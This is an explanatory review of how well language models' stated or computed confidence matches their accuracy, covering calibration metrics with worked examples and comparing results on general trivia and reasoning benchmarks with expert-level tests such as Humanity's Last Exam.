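# Calibration of language models on expert-knowledge questions, compared with general reasoning and knowledge benchmarks

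## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer questions wrongly, and a wrong answer often reads exactly like a right one. One remedy is to attach a confidence to every answer, a number from 0% to 100% that gives the chance that the answer is right. A model is calibrated when these numbers match how often its answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right, and half of those given with 50% confidence. The same standard applies to weather forecasts. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on image recognition, gives the example that if a forecast puts the chance of rain at 70% on ten occasions, it should rain on seven of them.

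Calibration matters when people use a model's confidence to make decisions. A clinic might let software handle the questions it answers with more than 90% confidence and send the rest to a doctor. This rule depends on those answers being correct more than 90% of the time on the questions the clinic actually gets. Much of the early evidence on language models' calibration came from trivia, school-level science, arithmetic and broad multiple-choice exams. Medicine, law and research require specialist knowledge, and a model that is well calibrated on general questions may be badly calibrated on specialist ones. Comparing calibration on the two kinds of question is difficult because studies differ in what they record as "confidence" and in the formula they apply to it.

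Calibration also differs from accuracy. A program that picks one of four options at random, with 25% confidence in each pick, will be right a quarter of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated even though its answers are worthless. *AugMix* (2019), another image-recognition paper, makes the same point about random classifiers in general. A more accurate model can even be worse calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small image-recognition network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one from 2016 on the same pictures. The newer network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

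### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can therefore ask for the option letter alone, read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and rescale them to sum to 1. This is the simplest form of token probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, uses this method and explains that the model must see the options because the probability of a correct answer is otherwise split among its possible wordings. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" each get part of the probability, so neither figure alone gives the model's confidence that the answer is Washington.

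Token probability is harder to use as a measure of confidence for long answers. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks with length regardless of content. For example, a hundred tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.37. Averaging over the tokens avoids this shrinkage, and *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025), a study of clinical questions, includes such an average among its methods. However, an average gives words like "of" and "the" as much weight as the name of the disease.

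A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. The probability it states, in words or numbers, is called verbalized confidence, and collecting it requires no access to the model's internals. Papers differ in how they ask. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made of very hard academic questions, prompts for an explanation, then an answer, then a "confidence score between 0% and 100%". Its grading instructions fill in 100% when a response contains no score, which could affect its calibration figures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asks for a probability on each option of a multiple-choice question and rescales the probabilities if they don't sum to 1. Testoni and Calixto wait until the model has answered, then show it the question and answer again and ask for a score. These procedures won't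 necessarily give the same number.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, combines elements of both approaches. The model first proposes an answer. The experimenter then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token "(A)", regardless of anything it writes about its own certainty. In one variant, the prompt first lists five of the model's own attempts at the question, so the proposed answer appears alongside other possible answers. This variant improved the judgments considerably on short answers, but less on long ones such as computer code.

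Answer consistency does without any self-assessment. The experimenter puts the same question to the model ten times, with the usual randomness in text generation left on, and counts. If seven of the ten responses reach the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. Semantic entropy is a close relative: it groups responses that mean the same thing and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

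where $p_k$ is the share of responses in group $k$. Ten identical responses give 0, and a split of seven, two and one gives about 0.80. Entropy runs the opposite way from confidence and is not a probability, so a researcher has to convert it to the 0-to-1 scale before calibration means anything. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, a benchmark of scientific question answering, leave out methods that yield only rankings or unnormalized scores for just this reason. They also point to the obvious hazard of counting agreement, which is that a model that makes the same mistake ten times over gets full confidence for it. Ten samples cost ten times the computation, too. Which of these sources holds up best on expert questions is an empirical matter, and the formulas below apply to all of them alike.

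### One hundred answers

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 70% confidence. It gets 48 of the 60 right at 95% confidence (80%) and 28 of the 40 right at 70% confidence (70%). Its accuracy is therefore 0.76, and its mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85.

Overconfidence is the difference between the two:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = 0.85 - 0.76 = 0.09.$$

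A negative value means the model is underconfident. Michael and colleagues take this definition from psychology, where researchers have long applied it to people. The sign shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but opposite errors cancel. A model whose confidence is 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half scores zero.

To see where on the scale the trouble lies, one has to go back to the definition. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

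$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: among answers with confidence $p$, the share of right ones is $p$. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. A reliability diagram is the plot of that comparison, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, points above it underconfidence. The example has two points. One, at 0.70 and 0.70, lies on the diagonal, while the other, at 0.95 and 0.80, hangs 15 points beneath it. The plain version of the diagram gives no hint of how many answers each point stands for,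 and a dramatic-looking dip may rest on a handful.

Expected calibration error (ECE) takes account of the numbers. It averages the size of the gaps and weights each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr| = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09.$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ the total. ECE equals the overconfidence in this example only because neither bin is underconfident. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, ECE is larger than the overconfidence.

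RMS calibration error squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights, and takes the root:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2} = \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.0225} \approx 0.116.$$

RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so large gaps count for more than in expected calibration error (ECE), which uses absolute gaps. As *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) points out, ECE is never larger than RMS error, and the two are equal only if every bin has a gap of the same size. This affects comparisons between expert and general questions because papers use different metrics. Phan and colleagues report RMS error for Humanity's Last Exam, using an implementation from the *PixMix* paper, while Testoni and Calixto report ECE for clinical questions, so part of any difference between their figures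 comes from the formulas.

The choice of bins adds a smaller uncertainty of the same kind. When a bin holds few answers, chance alone produces a gap between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. *AugMix* uses bins of exactly 100 predictions. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, because models often state absolute certainty. Kadavath and colleagues also calculate ECE using only the option the model rates most likely, and note that including the other options would have made the figure smaller.

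The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example a right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. At 70% the amounts are 0.09 and 0.49. So

$$B = \frac{48 \times 0.0025 + 12 \times 0.9025 + 28 \times 0.09 + 12 \times 0.49}{100} = 0.1935,$$

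or about 0.194. What makes this measure attractive to statisticians is that it is a proper scoring rule: on average, no other number does better than the true probability. ECE carries no such guarantee.

The Brier score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on calibration, as an identity in the appendix of *AugMix* shows. The score is the sum of the squared RMS calibration error and refinement, which is the average over bins of accuracy times one minus accuracy. (The identity is exact when all answers in a bin share the same confidence, as they do here.) For the 100 answers, the calibration part is 0.0135 and the refinement is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.18. More than nine tenths of the score therefore comes from right and wrong answers sharing the same confidence, not from miscalibration. How much right and wrong answers can mix in this way depends on how hard the test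 is. A perfectly calibrated model that cannot tell which of its answers are right scores 0.25 on a test where it is right half the time and 0.0475 on one where it is right 95% of the time. A very hard test can also produce a low score. Kadavath and colleagues observe that their small models could reach a low Brier score on programming tasks almost trivially, since nearly everything they wrote was wrong. Brier scores from an easy set and a hard set should therefore not be used to compare calibration unless the two parts are reported separately.

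The last measure concerns discrimination, the power of the confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a plain meaning behind its name. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

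The example's 76 right and 24 wrong answers can be paired, one right with one wrong, in 1,824 ways. In 48 × 12 = 576 pairs, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one 70%. In 28 × 12 = 336, the confidence levels are reversed, and the remaining 912 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is (576 + 456) / 1,824, or about 0.57, not much better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 0.57 if the two confidence levels were 20% and 10%, but calibration would be much worse.

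### Good calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Two variations on the example show that a model can have either property without the other. Both keep the same 76 right and 24 wrong answers and change only the confidence. In the flat case, the model gives every answer 76% confidence, which equals its average accuracy. In the inflated case, it gives every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 90%.

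| Confidence scores | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (95% and 70%) | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.116 | 0.194 | 0.57 |
| Flat (76% throughout) | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.50 |
| Inflated (99% if right, 90% if wrong) | 0.968 | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.441 | 0.194 | 1.00 |

The flat scores are perfectly calibrated by every measure and have the best Brier score in the table, but they can't help a clinic decide which answers to pass to a doctor. The inflated scores would let the clinic catch every mistake with a cut-off at 95%, but someone who takes them at face value will believe that each of 24 wrong answers has a 90% chance of being right. The inflated scores have the same Brier score as the original example to three decimals, which is a good reason not to judge by the Brier score alone.

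The inflated scores are also easier to fix than the flat ones. Recalibration adjusts scores using a rule fitted on questions with known answers. Such a rule could turn 99% into 100% and 90% into 0%, which would make the inflated scores perfect. No rule could do this for the flat scores, because they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Müller and colleagues make the same point about real models, arguing that no later adjustment can recover information that the scores have lost.

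Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models gave nearly the same token probabilities on every question. If that shared value is close to the model's average accuracy, ECE is low even though the probabilities barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found the opposite pattern. When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) separated right from wrong answers well but was poorly calibrated because its values stayed around 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC.

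Testoni and Calixto tested ten openly available models on clinical questions. With semantic entropy as the confidence score, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best AUROC but ranked among the worst for calibration. Its AUROC lead over the runner-up, a model some ten times its size, was statistically significant. Their calibration figure is the average of ECE and the Brier score, which they combine because the two rank models similarly. The Brier score tends to rise as accuracy nears one half, and Llama-3.2-3B was right on 48% to 57% of questions in seven of the eleven specialties, so some of its poor calibration rank may reflect wrong answers more than wrong confidence. The split between AUROC and calibration is probably real, but its size is hard to judge from that average.

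### The question sets

A few collections of questions, known as benchmarks, supply most of the evidence. On the general side:

- TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short free-text answers.
- SciQ has school-level science questions with four options.
- BoolQ has true-or-false questions on general knowledge.
- GSM8K has school arithmetic in story form, such as the change from $20 after a purchase of fruit, and takes several steps per problem.
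- MMLU is a large four-option exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. Leading models were already above 90% on it when Phan and colleagues wrote in 2025.

On the expert side:

- MedQA takes its questions from medical licensing exams.
- GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that looking things up does not settle them.
- MedXpertQA has harder medical questions, including material from the board exams that specialists sit.
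- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

These sets differ in format as well as subject, and format affects how confident a model should be. Random guessing gets half of BoolQ's questions right, so a model with no idea of the answer should report 50% confidence. On a four-option exam, it should report 25%. Only about a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam is multiple choice. The rest requires an exact answer, which blind guessing almost never produces, so the model should report close to 0% there. A model that never reports less than 50% confidence would look reasonably well calibrated on BoolQ and very badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam because of format alone.

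The distinction between general and expert questions is also a matter of degree. An expert-knowledge question is one that normally takes training in a field to answer. MMLU counts as a general benchmark, yet it contains sections on professional law and professional medicine. One of the TriviaQA questions that Kadavath and colleagues print asks where the intercostal muscles are (between the ribs), which a medical student learns early. The subject list of Humanity's Last Exam includes chess and classical ballet, and its reviewers could accept a film-trivia question if it was hard enough. Müller and colleagues sort their benchmarks by the amount of reasoning involved, placing MMLU in the lowest tier, with factual recall, and GPQA in the highest. The training a question requires also doesn't determine how hard it is for a model. Every model can fail a question about an obscure local custom that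 takes no training to answer, while a routine licensing-exam question that requires years of training can be easy for a model that has read the textbooks.

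## What have general reasoning and trivia benchmarks shown about calibration?

The belief that language models "mostly know what they know" comes from the 2022 Anthropic paper with that title. Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nearly all their experiments used base models, which have learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text but have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

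The questions came from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Some question sets were designed to be difficult, such as TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. The largest model's probabilities were close to its accuracy when the prompt included lettered answer options, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Within BIG-Bench, calibration was no worse on tasks with low accuracy than on the others.

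Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, where the model has to write out its chosen answer in full. Kadavath and colleagues also replaced the last option with "none of the above", which sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration. The largest model chose that option too rarely, and twenty worked examples didn't help. Including "none of the above" requires a model to judge whether any of the other options is right, rather than only compare them. People asking a model real questions seldom supply four options with one guaranteed to be correct.

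For open questions, the same paper trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before answering. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and the target for each was the share of correct answers among 30 samples. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated, and AUROC was 0.864. On other tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.928 on simple arithmetic to 0.624 on the word problems of GSM8K and 0.606 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Calibration learned on trivia often carried over poorly to new tasks, including GSM8K, and the predictions were mostly too low. Adding arithmetic, LAMBADA and programming to the training data raised AUROC on GSM8K to 0.752, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on those problems.

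It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflected a model's knowledge of itself, since a model could do well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size, pretrained on different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it alone could answer than on those only the other could answer, but only by about six points. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 newer models on six benchmarks, goes further and concludes that the models show no signs of self-knowledge specific to each model.

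### After chat training

Chatbots go through a second training stage, post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after this stage on part of MMLU. Before post-training, the probabilities the model gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards, its calibration was much worse. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried.

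Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage to calibration in their own RLHF model, and making all its probabilities less extreme by the same rule largely repaired it on three evaluations. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which groups answers by meaning, found that base models with a billion parameters or fewer are already well calibrated, so size may matter less than it seemed in 2022. It also found that some kinds of post-training harm calibration more than others, and that step-by-step reasoning before the answer can harm it too.

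If chat training distorts the probabilities, one could ask the chatbot for a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried this with five chat models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models answered in their own words, and another language model checked the answers. Tian and colleagues compared answer consistency over ten samples, their stand-in for the model's internal probability, with verbalized confidence, requested either for one guess or for each of four guesses. The calibration errors for GPT-4 were:

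| Confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

(Their definition of ECE mentions squared gaps, so it is safer not to set these figures beside those of other papers.)

The paper became known for showing that asking a model to state its confidence as a number often halved the error, although Claude 1's stated confidence on SciQ was worse than its agreement score. The error varied more between benchmarks than between methods. With one guess, GPT-4's error was about fifteen times as high on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA as on trivia, and neither set of questions requires professional training. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they used a base model and lettered options,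 while Tian and colleagues used chat models and open answers. We can't tell from the two papers which of these changes made calibration worse.

Later studies have found verbalized confidence less reliable. Müller and colleagues found that chat models answering scientific questions default to a few high confidence values, whether or not the answer is right. Results on ordinary material are similar. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), all five models tested on questions about Wikipedia tables were overconfident. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, but it was right 76.2% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.522. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same ECE as GPT-4o (0.235 against 0.234) but an AUROC of 0.812, so its confidence was far more useful for identifying mistakes.

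### Law and ethics beside arithmetic and common sense

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, an early comparison across kinds of knowledge, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models for verbalized confidence on eight sets of questions, including MMLU's professional law and business ethics sections. Most stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The paper concludes that all the methods they tested struggle on tasks that need professional knowledge, but its results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests.

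| Question set | GPT-4, ECE | GPT-3.5, ECE | GPT-3.5 with reasoning, ECE | GPT-3.5 with reasoning, AUROC | GPT-3.5, five samples, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.310 | 0.660 | 0.101 | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 0.161 | 0.260 | 0.220 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Professional law | 0.173 | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Business ethics | 0.085 | 0.234 | 0.300 | 0.560 | 0.790 |

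With a plain prompt, both models were worse calibrated on school arithmetic than on law, and GPT-4 was best calibrated on business ethics. From the first two columns alone, specialist knowledge would not appear to be a particular problem for calibration.

The pattern changes in the third column, where GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step before it answered. Its calibration error (ECE) on arithmetic fell from 0.660 to 0.101, while its error on law hardly moved. The arithmetic error had been high mostly because the model was answering without doing the calculation. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy closer to its stated confidence, but that confidence did not become much better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.548). The effect was stronger in GPT-4, which got 93.6% of GSM8K right with step-by-step reasoning and stated 100% confidence on every question. This gives an excellent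 ECE of 0.064, but the confidence scores are no help in finding the errors. Law may have improved so little because reasoning can supply a missing calculation but can't easily supply a legal rule that the model never learned.

Answer consistency shows the same split. Measuring consistency across five sampled answers raised AUROC on arithmetic to 0.927, because wrong sums tend to differ between samples. AUROC reached only 0.656 on law, but it was even lower on StrategyQA, a common-sense benchmark whose questions need only everyday facts and some inference, and fairly high on business ethics. The results on law and StrategyQA both show that methods that work on arithmetic may not work elsewhere.

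### Harder trivia, with and without options

Trivia is hard when the facts are obscure enough. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested nine models on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, the easiest; FaVIQ, built from questions people really ask; and SimpleQA, short questions designed to be hard. Asked in SimpleQA who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a leading model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

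GPT-4o got 90% of the TriviaQA questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071. It got 56% right on FaVIQ, with an ECE of 0.315, and 35% right on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.450. The smaller models did far worse on SimpleQA. Llama-3-8B got less than 5% right, with an ECE of 0.810. Because calibration error can be this large on questions that don't require expertise, a large error on a specialist exam isn't by itself evidence that the expert subject matter is the cause.

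Chhikara then asked the same questions with four options: the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by a language model. GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.037. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, and its ECE fell from 0.750 to 0.320. Chhikara presents this as a way to reduce overconfidence, based on a psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

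A simpler explanation that fits much of the data is that the options improved calibration mainly by making the questions easier to answer correctly, while confidence hardly changed. When a model is overconfident at every level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this rough estimate, mean confidence was 83% without options and 79% with them for GPT-4o-mini, and 80% and 77% for GPT-4o. Some of the gain in accuracy is luck, since GPT-4o-mini would have scored about 31% if it had answered the same 8% correctly and guessed at random on the rest. We can learn little from the results with options about how the model would perform when a user provides none.

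On TriviaQA, the options slightly worsened GPT-4o's calibration, raising its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suspects inflated confidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. With options, GPT-4o was wrong on only 4.5% of the questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of the ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

### Models against trivia teams

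*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people are better calibrated than models, using live trivia competitions. Each of its 243 questions is a series of clues that point to one answer and get progressively easier. A team may interrupt ("buzz") at any point. An early right answer wins, but a wrong one loses points, so a good player has to judge when they are confident enough to answer. Seventeen human trivia teams played against each other and against GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small open model.

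The top quarter of the human teams were clearly better than the models, and their rate of correct buzzes peaked at more than twice that of the best model. The other teams knew less than the GPT models for most of each question, but still usually had a better balance of right to wrong buzzes. In a separate survey of fifteen players, people who had the right answer were generally more than 50% likely to buzz, whereas the models stayed below 45%. The models also buzzed more often on wrong answers, including some bizarre ones, such as "Fermat's Little Theorem" when the answer was a work of philosophy.

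Two features of the design probably made the models look worse. First, the question writers could see the guesses of GPT-3.5, an older model related to two of those tested, and were told to keep it wrong until near the end of each question. Second, each model buzzed when its token probability passed a threshold that Sung and colleagues had set on older, easier questions. A threshold that suits easy questions will let through too many wrong answers on hard ones. This is itself a failure of calibration to carry over to harder questions, but human teams can adjust during a match and the models could not. Sung and colleagues also stress that the human players varied widely, with the strong ones beating the models comfortably and some of the others failing to do so.

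### The models of 2026

Newer models are often better calibrated, but they vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, asking each question three times. Fifty questions each covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of a particular word in a well-known book, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Always guessing at random with 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, came last with 0.367.

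Calibration varied substantially by question type. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on calculations. Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and word recall. The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating 25% confidence but answering correctly considerably more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. The one human volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105, but one person is too little evidence for a comparison with people in general.

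Calibration also varies widely between models on broader exams. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while several others were strongly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, all eight models were overconfident, Sonnet 5 by 10.1 points and the most overconfident model by 59.6.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) audited six models on a task closer to office work. Each model was given a folder of invented financial documents, tools to search it, and 41 questions. It answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with those documents mixed in with others. The answers were all in the files, so the audit tested search and reading more than stored knowledge.

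OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right, whether or not the evidence was buried. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. For its answers above 90%, confidence averaged 94.5% and accuracy was 94.8% with the clean folder, compared with 93.5% and 88.9% with the full folder, where the evidence was buried. Only about 65% of its answers with 80% to 89% confidence were right. Across all answers with a stated confidence, Fable 5 was overconfident by about 2 percentage points with the clean folder and 8 with the full one, while GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 16 and 19.

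Some of this gap may come from marking errors, since a model appears overconfident when its confident right answers are marked wrong. The automatic grader rejected right answers in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A more lenient check changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right, which would not close a 16-point gap unless most of them belonged to GPT-5.6 Sol. Trivia answer keys also contain errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found one that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight. Correcting such errors raised one model's measured accuracy by four points and another's by three.

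Sánchez also ran an easy quiz on reading charts, where GPT-5.6 Sol was better calibrated than Fable 5, the reverse of their ranking on the much harder folder. Both models got 97.1% of the quiz right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, less than 1 point above its accuracy, while Fable 5's was 89.3%, about 8 points too low. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was also about 98% on the folder, despite the harder questions.

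A good calibration score on general questions therefore supports a claim only about the kind of model, question and format tested. For example, there is good evidence that base models are well calibrated when they choose between lettered options on BIG-Bench. These studies don't support the broader claim that language models are well calibrated in general, and they don't justify assuming so in a hospital or a law firm. They also don't show that calibration fails because a question requires specialist knowledge. Testing that would require varying the expertise a question needs while holding its difficulty and format fixed. The comparison of law with arithmetic comes closest, but the law questions came with four options while the arithmetic problems required a number.

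## How large is the confidence gap on questions written at the frontier of expert knowledge?

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from specialists' questions. The tasks include translating a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script and working out how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organizers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, so the low initial scores were partly by design.

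*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, reports that 41% of the questions are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine combined, 10% in computer science, 9% in physics, and 9% in the humanities and social sciences together. HLE results are therefore largely about mathematics and may not apply to fields such as medicine or law.

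A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares each answer with the key. HLE's calibration figures are RMS errors of verbalized confidence, so they don't measure token probabilities or answer consistency.

### The first results

The models of early 2025 had low accuracy and poor calibration. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with an RMS calibration error of 89%. The most accurate model, o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, with a calibration error of 80%, according to Scale AI. DeepSeek R1, also tested only on text questions, had the lowest calibration error, 73%, with 8.5% accuracy.

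A model could be well calibrated here without knowing the answers. If GPT-4o had stated 3% confidence on every question, its calibration error would have been close to zero.

HLE's leaderboard doesn't give the models' average confidence, but accuracy and RMS error together confine it to a range. Overconfidence can't exceed ECE, and ECE can't exceed RMS error, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus RMS error. There is also a floor. The squared gap in a bin can't be larger than the confidence if the model is overconfident there, or larger than the accuracy if it is underconfident. Averaging over the bins gives

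$$\text{RMS}^2 - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{mean confidence} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} + \text{RMS},$$

with everything on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o the floor is 0.89² − 0.027, or about 0.77, and the ceiling is about 0.92. On average, then, the model stated somewhere between 77% and 92% confidence in answers of which fewer than 3% were right.

GPT-4o was about as confident on SimpleQA's obscure trivia as on HLE, and Chhikara found it right 35% of the time on SimpleQA. The comparison is loose because the prompts and scoring differ, but it suggests that the gap on HLE was so wide because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed about the same.

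### Accuracy can lower the error by itself

Suppose a model states 100% confidence on every question. The gap between its confidence and accuracy is 100 minus its accuracy, and its RMS calibration error is the same apart from a little sampling noise between bins. Its confidence carries no information, yet its calibration error falls whenever its accuracy rises, which makes it a useful baseline for the HLE leaderboard.

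The table shows some of the entries for comparison. Scale AI reported the February 2026 figures as of 18 February and the GPT-5.4 Pro figures as of 1 May. All numbers are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

| Entry | Date of figures | Accuracy | RMS error | Error if always certain | Mean confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7 | 89 | 97 | 92 |
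| o3-mini (text only) | Early 2025 | 13.4 | 80 | 87 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 21.6 | 72 | 78 | 94 |
| Low-error entry | August 2025 | 20.3 | 34 | 80 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6 | 49 | 68 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 45.9 | 50 | 54 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3 | 38 | 56 | 82 |
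| Highest accuracy | November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 | 94 |
| Second-highest accuracy | November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 | 67 |

Calibration error fell from 89 for GPT-4o to 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these two figures are not evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more cautious about the questions it couldn't answer. It answered far more questions correctly, and over the same rise in accuracy, the error of a model that is always certain would have fallen even further, from 97 to 54. The same goes for the most accurate entry of November 2026, whose error of 39 is only six points below that of an always-certain model with the same accuracy.

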